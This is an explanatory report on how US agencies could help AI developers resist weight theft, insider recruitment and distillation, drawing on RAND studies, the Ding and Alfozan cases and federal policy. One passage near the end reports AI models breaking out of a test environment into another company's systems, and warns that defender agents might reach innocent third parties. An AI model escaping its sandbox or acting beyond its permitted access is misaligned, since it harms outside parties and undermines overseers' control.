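# How US security agencies can help AI companies against foreign hacking and insider recruitment

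## What needs protecting, and which agencies could help?

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Foreign states want what these companies have, and the companies mostly pay for and run their own defences. Since 2023, successive US administrations have promised that security agencies would help protect them against hackers and insiders (employees, contractors or others who misuse their authorised access). This help can take three forms: threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, how, and what technical signs a company can use to recognise the attack; vetting, which means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before or during employment; and written security guidance.

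### What a thief would want

The most obvious thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) explained that using a stolen model takes far less effort than making one. Making one takes vast computing power, data and accumulated technique; RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training begins, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are old by now, but the exact sums matter less than the gap between them.

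Stolen weights are a finished product, unlike a stolen design document. Someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to find the alloys, build the factory and test the result, and may fail at any of these steps. A copy of the weights works as well as the original, and the owner still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing. A developer that offers its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them, but it can do neither on a thief's computers. It also can't recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

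The size of model weights helps the defender. The largest models fill terabytes of storage, so a company has some chance of noticing a copy leaving its network. Most staff can also do their work without read access to the whole file.

AI companies also need to protect their training methods, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A rival who obtained those techniques could save years. A stolen method is like a design document, since the thief must still supply the chips and data. But it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which becomes outdated.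 Methods are also harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and an employee can reveal one in a conversation at a conference.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for such knowledge and judge that the top two might need government support. These two levels involve isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies can buy some of these protections, but probably not all of them.

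Finally, data and plans need protection. As RAND points out, much training data comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so a developer often doesn't have exclusive access to it. Data that the company produced itself is more worth stealing. Plans would show a rival government what the company intends to train next and where its chips will go. An internal list of unfixed security flaws would help the next intruder.

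A rival can also take something of value without breaking in. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and a rival can do this without the owner's permission while posing as an ordinary customer. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned that China-based companies were doing this to American developers on an industrial scale, according to the NSA's news list (2026).

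### Secrets and clearances

Classified information is material that an authorised official has restricted because its release could damage national security. The main levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in rising order of the damage that officials expect from a leak. A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level; a facility clearance is the equivalent for a company. The holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that his official work requires the specific information. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on satellites may not read classified files about submarines.

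An AI developer's commercial model weights are normally unclassified private property, and the company decides who may access them, within the limits of employment and export law. But the agencies' intelligence about people trying to steal the weights is often classified. The government may therefore know of an operation against a company where nobody has the clearance to hear about it. Officials must then give an employee clearance, declassify the report, or rewrite it so that it can be shared.

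### Who does what

No single agency has the job of protecting AI developers. Congress and past presidents created each relevant agency for another purpose, and their powers only partly cover the AI industry. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 overview from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes eleven parts of the government with some role in AI security and warns that the division of labour may soon change. Seven offices matter most for countering hacking and insider recruitment.

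| Agency | What it has the power to do | Help it could give an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects foreign communications; secures military and classified networks; helps defence contractors protect theirs | Warnings drawn from foreign intelligence; technical support; guidance |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends most civilian federal networks; advises the operators of critical infrastructure | Alerts, technical signs of attack, guidance |
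| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates hacking and foreign spying inside the country; makes arrests | Warnings to targets; advice on suspicious approaches to staff; criminal cases against thieves |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Oversees the intelligence agencies and sets their priorities | More collection on threats to developers; pressure on agencies to share it |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Investigates people who need clearances; supervises contractors that hold classified information | Vetting and clearances, where a company has classified work |
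| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models under voluntary agreements; writes guidelines | A civilian point of contact; guidelines |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Department of Commerce | Licenses exports of sensitive technology | Rulings on which technology a foreign employee may see |

The NSA has the most information to share. The agency describes two missions on its website: foreign signals intelligence, which is the interception of communications and other electronic signals, and the protection of national security systems, with special attention to defence contractors. An AI developer with no military business falls outside the groups the NSA has traditionally protected, even when the agency's intelligence concerns that developer.

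The NSA's intelligence mission also focuses on foreign targets. If a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer in San Francisco, the NSA might intercept a message about it overseas, but the FBI has the power to question and arrest the engineer. His employer controls his access to the model weights, but it learns of the recruitment only if one of the agencies warns it.

CISA has long worked with companies to defend against hacking, and Horizon notes that it already runs a cyber defence initiative with leading AI companies. But it is short of staff. By June 2026, it had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has the systems to vet people, but a private company cannot simply request a clearance for an employee who handles no classified information.

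The export bureau is involved because its rules can apply to a company's own staff. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, and the company may need a licence first. This check covers technology and nationality, not whether the employee is honest. The bureau's work used to centre on chips and the machines that make them. Horizon reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular AI model, so the bureau's reach over developers may be growing.

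CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. It is not a security agency in the usual sense, and it cannot compel anyone. President Biden created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department gave it its current purpose in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* recounts. Its strength is its existing relationship with developers, who give it models to test.

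### From the AI Security Center to the 2026 memorandum

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) quotes him on the adoption of AI within "our national security systems and our defense industrial base", which suggests the centre was meant chiefly for the government's own use of AI. But Nakasone also raised theft from the beginning, saying that the country must keep foreign actors from stealing American AI capabilities, according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, put more weight on theft a year later. He told a Washington conference that the centre could provide value by protecting intellectual property and defending models against improper use, according to a report on the website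 of the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing.

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, as it has officially been called since autumn 2026, is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with defence contractors. The NSA gives the centre's goal as defending the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry and others. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk pledges SpaceXSI rebrand after Trump's executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Under the same policy, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change seems to be in wording only. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition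 of AI for now, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks, word for word, as in June 2025.

Biden made helping private developers presidential policy in October 2024, when he issued National Security Memorandum 25. According to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, he instructed agencies to ensure that the AI industry could get relevant counterintelligence information, meaning information about foreign spying. Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026.

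Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration's general programme for AI, agencies are to work with leading American developers so that the private sector can "protect AI innovations from security risks, including malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI are to lead, with appropriate intelligence agencies. The commitment appears under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations" in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the full text.

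That recommendation is one sentence in a long document, with no deadline, budget or method. It matters mainly because it covers insiders as well as hackers. Two other recommendations in the plan are related, but neither specifically covers AI developers. A planned centre for sharing information on AI security threats would serve critical infrastructure sectors, such as power and water. The plan also calls for collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign AI projects, but it mentions only government bodies as recipients.

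The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum, is more concrete. Trump gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the DNI and the NSA director, working through the AI Security Center, 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". No company has to accept. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, help with personnel vetting, joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, better physical and cyber security for data centres, and technical support like that for defence contractors, but agencies don't have to offer any particular item. The memorandum names distillation as a threat.

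*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes NSPM-11 as a turn from careful governance to fast adoption. The two administrations look rather alike on protecting developers, since both told agencies to share what they know about foreign threats. But the agencies in charge changed between the Action Plan and the memorandum. The memorandum's section on partnerships puts defence and intelligence officials in charge together with the Energy Department, and leaves out Homeland Security, which houses CISA, and Commerce, which houses CAISI.

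Under NSPM-11, the DNI must also prioritize intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. This covers the AI that other countries build and use. It overlaps with intelligence on their plans to steal from American developers, which is a separate collection target. Jay Clayton, the current DNI, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group formed in October 2026 to recommend federal policy.

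### Three kinds of help

The policy documents discuss the different kinds of help together, but an example shows why they need to be treated separately. Suppose a foreign intelligence service sets up a fake recruitment firm and approaches an engineer who maintains the servers where a developer stores its model weights.

Threat intelligence would be information about the foreign intelligence service. A useful warning would name the fake company and list the addresses it writes from, and it would have to arrive before the engineer agreed to anything. The NSA or the FBI might have that information, probably in classified form, and it would lose its value once the service changed its cover.

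To vet the engineer, investigators would look at his finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, partly in records that no private employer can search. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does this for people who need clearances. Someone who has done nothing wrong can lose a job over such a check, so vetting raises questions of fairness that a list of suspicious addresses does not.

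Written guidance would mention neither of them, but it might recommend that no one person be able to copy the weights without a colleague's approval, which would help against this engineer and any other. The NSA, CISA and CAISI can publish such advice for every developer at once, without anyone needing a clearance, and Congress has required some of it by law.

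## How do foreign states and insiders try to steal from AI companies?

The two best-documented cases at American AI developers both involve engineers who already worked there. A jury convicted one for taking documents from Google. Prosecutors accuse the other of planting a recorder at OpenAI, and he has pleaded not guilty. Neither case currently has a court finding that a foreign government was involved. The evidence on other routes (false job applications, pressure on staff, network break-ins and distillation) is thinner, and much of it consists of warnings.

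### Employees who copy files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to write software for the supercomputers that train its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files from the company's network to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded them to his own computer. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They would have helped a rival build a computer for training models, but the charges did not concern model weights.

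Accounts differ on how much the former Google engineer took. Prosecutors first alleged that he took more than 500 files, raised the figure to more than 1,000 in a 2025 indictment, and showed the jury evidence about more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), drawing on Reuters, puts the total at about 14,000 pages, of which 105, or less than one per cent, contained trade secrets.

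A Chinese company recruited Ding as chief technology officer in June 2022, less than a month after his first upload, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. He worked for it from China between October 2022 and March 2023, while a colleague regularly scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he were there. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors it would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

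Google noticed him when he moved files to a personal account while he was in China. Less than a week after Google asked about the transfer, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. He resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. Google staff then found the camera footage of the badge trick. The company's own monitoring caught him, but apparently about a year and a half after he started taking files.

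Google referred the case to the FBI. Ding was arrested on 6 March 2024, a day after a grand jury indicted him, according to the US Department of Justice. He first faced four counts of stealing trade secrets. By his trial in January 2026, he faced seven, plus seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. The Justice Department called it the country's first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

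That distinction lasted about seven months, until the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts of the conviction on 20 August 2026, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reason, that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did apply to a Chinese government-backed programme for attracting technology talent, but only in late 2023, after the period the judge was considering.

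The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. His lawyers had asked for three months at home, and the sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months in prison, so the judge regarded the sentence as severe. In October, the government targeted those who might have gained from the theft, sanctioning five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

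His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could open much of the material, but the jury did not accept this as an excuse. If the claim was true, Google had given too many people access, and no warning from an intelligence agency would have fixed that.

### Listening devices

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and business deals. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the recorder had been there for about two days. The suspect is Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025.

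OpenAI used its own models to identify the device and its origin, and says this led it to a specific employee. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building placed Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about half a dozen times in September, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The company then installed a camera, which recorded him entering and looking behind the television on 5 October. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a second recorder. OpenAI had by then contacted the FBI, whose agents arrested him on 9 October, and the company fired him.

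Prosecutors charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not say in the complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The suspicion that a foreign state was involved comes mainly from the arguments over bail. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), relaying WIRED, reports that prosecutors alleged a member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent contact with Alfozan in 2025 and 2026 and was recruiting him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying Fortune, adds that he had searched an internal tool for OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with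 HUMAIN, the Saudi state AI company. The Saudi consulate offered to cover his bail. His lawyers answered that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was a permanent resident applying for citizenship. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody as a flight risk.

Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that by November prosecutors had found hundreds of audio files, including dozens from conversations at OpenAI throughout September. They said the employee had uploaded some to an online storage service. If so, someone was recording at OpenAI for weeks before anyone looked behind that television. But the prosecutors' case for a Saudi link had weakened, and they admitted to the court that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign state.

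Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. The judge remarked that the case so far involved "no spy story", as The Times of Israel reported in *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. This is compatible with the earlier admission, because an engineer may have such material for his work without having stolen it. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a delay.

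Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the case had national security implications, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. He later cited it as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States but did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable. A state's role is therefore suspected but unproved. The alleged job offer is weak evidence for it, since a government building an AI industry would probably try to bring its engineers home whether or not it wanted their employers' secrets.

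### Pressure and offers after hiring

A foreign service can also target an employee whom the company has already checked and trusts. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its 2026 share sale, warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join. Anthropic presented this as a risk and described no incident.

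The closest thing to a public case involves Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies but is not one of the AI developers. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking its employees. Following or frightening staff could be a way to get secrets out of them, but a stalking charge does not show what the accused wanted or that he was working for anyone.

Offers of money or a better job are harder to classify than threats because most of them are legal. In the prosecutors' chronology, for example, Ding began uploading files before the Chinese company offered him a job, so the offer may have resulted from the theft or had little to do with it. The uploads began about three years after Google hired him, so a background check in 2019 could not have found the outside job, which did not exist yet.

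### Applicants with false identities

Anthropic went further about job applicants, writing that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Companies selling shares routinely list every risk their lawyers can think of, as an expert on share sales points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so most such passages are poor evidence that anything has happened. Anthropic's statement about applicants is stronger evidence because it describes the past, though Anthropic gave no number and named no country.

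The best-known scheme of this kind is North Korean. A worker abroad applies for a remote computing job using a real American's stolen identity. The employer sends a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice keeps it switched on, often alongside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker then controls it remotely while appearing to be in the country.

The National Law Review's *Laptop Farms Highlight Identity Fraud Risks Of Remote Work* describes two prosecutions. In July 2025 a court sentenced an Arizona woman for running a laptop farm from her home that reached more than 300 companies and made over $17 million. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced the sentencing of two Americans whose scheme used at least 80 stolen identities to place workers at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million. These cases concerned American employers in general, not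 AI developers specifically.

The main aim of North Korea's infiltration scheme seems to be wages. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*, an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, cites an estimate that the scheme earns the North Korean government $800 million a year. It also reports that groups tracking such threats found a 220 per cent rise in infiltrated companies over twelve months, though part of that rise may come from employers getting better at detecting infiltrators. US agencies openly blame the North Korean state, and in July 2026 the State Department and the FBI issued a warning with ten allied nations. The people sentenced in the two prosecutions were Americans who had helped the scheme.

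An AI developer that hires a fraudulent remote worker risks losing more than the salary it pays him. He can use his company laptop to read whatever his role allows, and a government that now wants him to earn cash could later ask him for files. Employers often discover the fraud when someone notices on a video call that the new colleague is not the person who was interviewed, but sometimes they first hear of it from the police, a government agency or the person whose identity was stolen, according to The National Law Review's *So, You Hired a Fraudulent Employee* (2026).

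### Network intrusion

Outside hackers would have to get into a company's network, reach the systems that hold the model weights or research files, and send a copy out without anyone stopping them. Anthropic told investors that foreign states or groups they sponsor could gain unauthorised access to its models and other intellectual property.

There appears to be no public case in which investigators have shown that a foreign state broke into an American AI developer's network and stole model weights, so there is no arrest, charge or verdict to assess. This doesn't show that the danger is small. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to try. Most of the details in the Ding and Alfozan cases came from American courts, and hackers working from abroad are much less likely to end up in one than an engineer in California.

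The line between a break-in and insider theft is also not always clear. An outsider who gets a remote job under a stolen name receives a real password, so a company that watches only for break-ins would see an ordinary employee logging in.

### Distillation

In distillation, a rival uses customer accounts to collect a very large number of a model's answers, then trains its own model on them. This does not require breaking into the company's systems. The result is an imitation, but it saves the rival some of the work that went into teaching the original model how to respond.

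Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reported that the agencies' joint warning of September 2026 called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The NSA attributed the campaigns to companies based in China, which is a narrower claim than the headline's attribution to China itself. The companies may have had orders or encouragement from the Chinese government, or neither. Their motive could simply be commercial, since any firm that is behind would want a cheaper way to get a competitive model.

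A developer can recognise distillation by patterns of use, such as groups of accounts that behave alike and ask for answers in bulk. Estimates of its scale therefore start with the developer's own records, and outsiders can rarely check them. The number of suspicious accounts or answers also doesn't measure how much a rival's model improved. Some honest customers look suspicious too. For example, a university team testing a model may send thousands of similar questions in an afternoon. Developers usually close suspicious accounts, but the customer may then open others under new names.

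### Who could have noticed first?

Government agencies and companies see different parts of the same theft. The table lists the kinds of clues each might have had before the damage was done.

| Route | What an agency might know | What only the company would normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files | Foreign travel; ties to foreign companies or state programmes | Unusual transfers; misuse of a badge |
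| Listening devices | Contact with foreign officials | The device; repeated visits to a room |
| Pressure and offers | A foreign service's plans and false companies | An employee's report of an approach |
| False identities | Stolen names; addresses of laptop farms | A new colleague who doesn't match the interview |
| Network intrusion | The attackers' tools, seen at other victims | Odd logins; large transfers out |
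| Distillation | Who stands behind a front company | The accounts and their questions |

Government information would probably help most against false identities. An employer sees only one plausible worker with one laptop, but investigators who search a laptop farm may find dozens of machines and can warn every company that sent one. They can also use lists of stolen names to warn employers. Much of this work doesn't require secret sources. Government information can also help against intrusion, because a state that attacks one company has often used the same tools on another.

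Ding's case is more mixed. For months his badge opened doors in California while he was working in China. Google had the badge records, and the government had records of people entering and leaving the country. Comparing them might have exposed the deception in late 2022, but nobody had a reason to do so. Chinese engineers often travel to China, and checking all such trips would cover many innocent people. Another missed clue was that he pitched to investors in rooms full of strangers, so a company that followed Chinese business news might have heard of the pitches without help from a spy agency. The theft itself consisted of uploads through Google's network, which only Google could have stopped.

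At OpenAI, the government had even less chance of discovering the threats before the company did. American intelligence might conceivably have intercepted a Saudi royal's messages to an engineer, but messages about a job would hardly have justified warning the engineer's employer. Someone had to look behind the television to find the recorder. Distillation also shows up first in the developer's records, although an agency might be able to identify who was paying for the accounts.

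### What the public record cannot show

All the cases described here were detected, so they overrepresent careless thieves. Ding moved files while he was in China and advertised his plans to investors, yet he went undetected for more than a year. A more careful employee could have avoided both mistakes, and the employer might never have learned of the theft.

Companies or the government may know of other cases and be keeping them secret. A company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about a theft, especially before selling shares. An intelligence agency may prefer to watch a foreign operation instead of ending it, or may fear that an arrest would reveal its source. Prosecutors choose charges they can prove in open court. A modest charge, such as the one against Alfozan, is therefore consistent both with espionage that the government has secret evidence of and with no espionage at all.

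The known cases are also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Ding and Alfozan were both foreign nationals with permanent residence, but two cases can't establish a pattern, and investigators may look harder at foreign staff than at others. An American who sold the same documents but was never suspected would not be among the known cases.

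## What can an AI company do alone, and where must it stop?

An AI developer has wide freedom to guard its own buildings, networks and staff, within the limits of employment law, but almost no freedom to access or interfere with someone else's computer, even one that holds its stolen files. Government help therefore matters most where the attacker is too strong for a company to stop alone, or where only the government is allowed to act.

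### What developers do now

Constantin, citing a Financial Times investigation of November 2026, reports that OpenAI's offices have turnstiles and "tented spaces" (presumably enclosures that keep others from seeing or overhearing the work). The company separates private meeting rooms from public ones and sets different entry rules for each. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a Menlo Park building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures limit what a dishonest employee can see or hear. They do little to protect files unless the company restricts its network in the same way, which Google may have failed to do in Ding's case.

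The companies have also hired people with experience of foreign spies. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, who announced the AI Security Center when he ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

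An AI company can hire a former CIA officer to teach its engineers how to recognise a fake recruiter. But the officer can't check whether a particular recruiter is fake, because he lost access to the agency's files and current threat intelligence when he left.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well these measures work. The descriptions come from the companies or from people familiar with their plans, and a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan, he was recording conversations at OpenAI a year after the company hired its FBI veteran. One such failure doesn't prove that the whole programme is ineffective, but it shows that a list of measures is weak evidence of security.

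### How strong an attacker can a company stop?

A more useful way to describe a company's security is by the kind of attacker it could probably stop, as RAND did in its 2024 study of model weights. RAND sorted attacks into five grades by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five matching security levels. A company at level three, for example, should be able to stop attacks of the first three grades.

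| Grade and level | Typical attacker | Rough upper limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking organisation on an ordinary operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
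| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The grades describe operations, so the same foreign intelligence service can appear in both of the last two rows. A developer that could withstand a service's routine attacks might fail to stop it once that country's leaders decided they needed the weights. The security a company needs therefore depends partly on how much a foreign government wants what the company has. The company can only guess at this, though an intelligence agency might know.

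A company can take many of the measures for the middle levels on its own. It can keep its weights in few places, limit the software that can read them, run an insider-threat programme and pay outside experts to attack its systems. For level five, RAND's researchers called for completely isolated networks, specially designed hardware that lets people use a model without releasing its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

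The last measure is to limit how fast data can leave the secure area, which slows theft of the weights because they are so large. Suppose a model fills two terabytes and the only connection out carries one megabyte per second. Sending out the whole file would take about 23 days, even if the thief used the full connection, while an ordinary written answer of a few kilobytes would pass at once. A service with millions of customers needs a much faster connection, so the limit is harder to set in practice. It also doesn't protect research methods, which may fit in a short document.

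RAND's researchers judged that level five was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the hardware did not exist, but money and engineering would not have solved the whole problem. The most capable attackers may use techniques that are years ahead of public knowledge, and a company cannot test its defences against techniques it does not know about. The NSA studies and uses such techniques, so it could perhaps tell a company that a defence would fail without explaining exactly how. A company also cannot investigate its staff the way a government can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later reached a similar view about research methods.

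The developers' own commitments suggest they were well short of level five in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it introduced security measures meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but it did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. That is probably close to RAND's third level. Google's safety framework used RAND's levels as targets for models with certain dangerous abilities, but those targets don't show what level Google had reached. In 2026, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk, while warning investors that a foreign state might still get in. No developer appears to have published an outside assessment that puts it at level four or five.

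In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubted that voluntary effort would close the gap. They compared four ways of governing AI security and rated self-regulation, even with government cooperation, "Low" for the security it would achieve. A large part of their reasoning is that strict security costs money and a competitor may choose to spend less. They expected cooperation to help only in particular areas and only at the companies that took part. Their ratings are informed judgements based on interviews and on seven sets of security rules from industries such as nuclear power and health care, not on tests of AI developers.

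### What the law allows

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) explains that the Act prohibits intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and sending code to damage a computer. The law has no exception for victims, so a developer may not enter a thief's server to read, copy or delete even its own stolen files.

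In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the hacking law by deciding that a person does not break it merely by using an authorised account for an improper purpose. The ruling doesn't help a company that wants to enter a thief's computer, where it has no account, but it does affect insider cases. An engineer who copies files that his job allows him to open may not have broken the hacking law, and prosecutors would need another one, such as the trade-secret law they used against Ding.

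The 2015 information-sharing law lets a company monitor its own network and use "defensive measures" on its own systems, or on those of another company that agrees in writing. The term excludes anything that destroys or substantially harms someone else's system, or gives the company unauthorised access to it. The law is temporary, and on 1 September 2026 Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expected Congress to extend it only until 11 December. If the law lapsed, companies would lose its express permission for defensive measures, but the older ban on entering other people's computers would remain.

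The same tool can be legal on a company's own network and illegal on an intruder's computer. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of a canary token, a hidden marker in a file that reports back when someone opens it. A developer may put one in a fake folder of "model weights" and record the address of anyone who opens the folder on its network. If a thief copies the file to his own computer and the marker keeps reporting from there, the developer may have broken the hacking law. A company may also build a fake server to attract intruders and record everything they send to it, but it may not install a program on an intruder's computer that takes screenshots.

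Searching for stolen model weights also carries legal risk. A developer's investigators are allowed to read an open criminal forum to see whether anyone is selling its weights. But entering a closed forum under a false name may count as unauthorised access, and using a real person's identity can bring a mandatory two-year prison sentence. Buying a sample to check whether the weights are genuine could break money laundering or sanctions laws, particularly since the buyer often doesn't know who the seller is.

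AI developers face an extra difficulty because they are likely to use their own models as defenders. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a series of actions with little supervision, might follow an intruder from the company's network to an innocent business's hacked computer and take countermeasures there. Raghavan and colleagues warn that the company can be liable even if no employee chose that step. Agents have already crossed such a boundary by accident. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a narrow test task.

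### Stolen weights on a rented server abroad

Suppose a developer discovers that a copy of its model weights left its network overnight. Its records show that the file went to a server that someone rents from a hosting company in another country. The developer found the address lawfully because it looked only at its own records.

| Step | Who may take it | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the connection, cancel the passwords used, preserve the records | The developer | Stops further copying; keeps evidence |
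| Warn other developers and the government about the address | The developer | Lets others check whether the same attacker has visited them |
| Ask the hosting company to suspend the customer and keep its records | The developer, though the host may refuse | Might freeze this copy quickly |
| Log in with a password the thief left behind, even just to look | Not the developer on its own authority | Might show who has the file |
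| Delete the file or flood the server with traffic | Not the developer on its own authority | Might remove or block this copy |
| Take over web addresses or disable connections through American companies | The developer or the government, with a court order | Cuts the thief off from some of his equipment |
| Search the server and question whoever rented it | Police in that country, perhaps at the FBI's request | Evidence; possibly an arrest |
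| Recall copies that the thief has already made | Nobody | Nothing |

The request to the hosting company is probably the developer's best chance in the first few hours. The host controls the machine, so it doesn't have to hack into it. It may want to drop a criminal customer. But it may also ignore foreign complaints, or local law may stop it from opening a customer's files. If the host allows the developer to examine the server, the developer needs that permission in writing and should ask a local lawyer whether the host had the right to give it.

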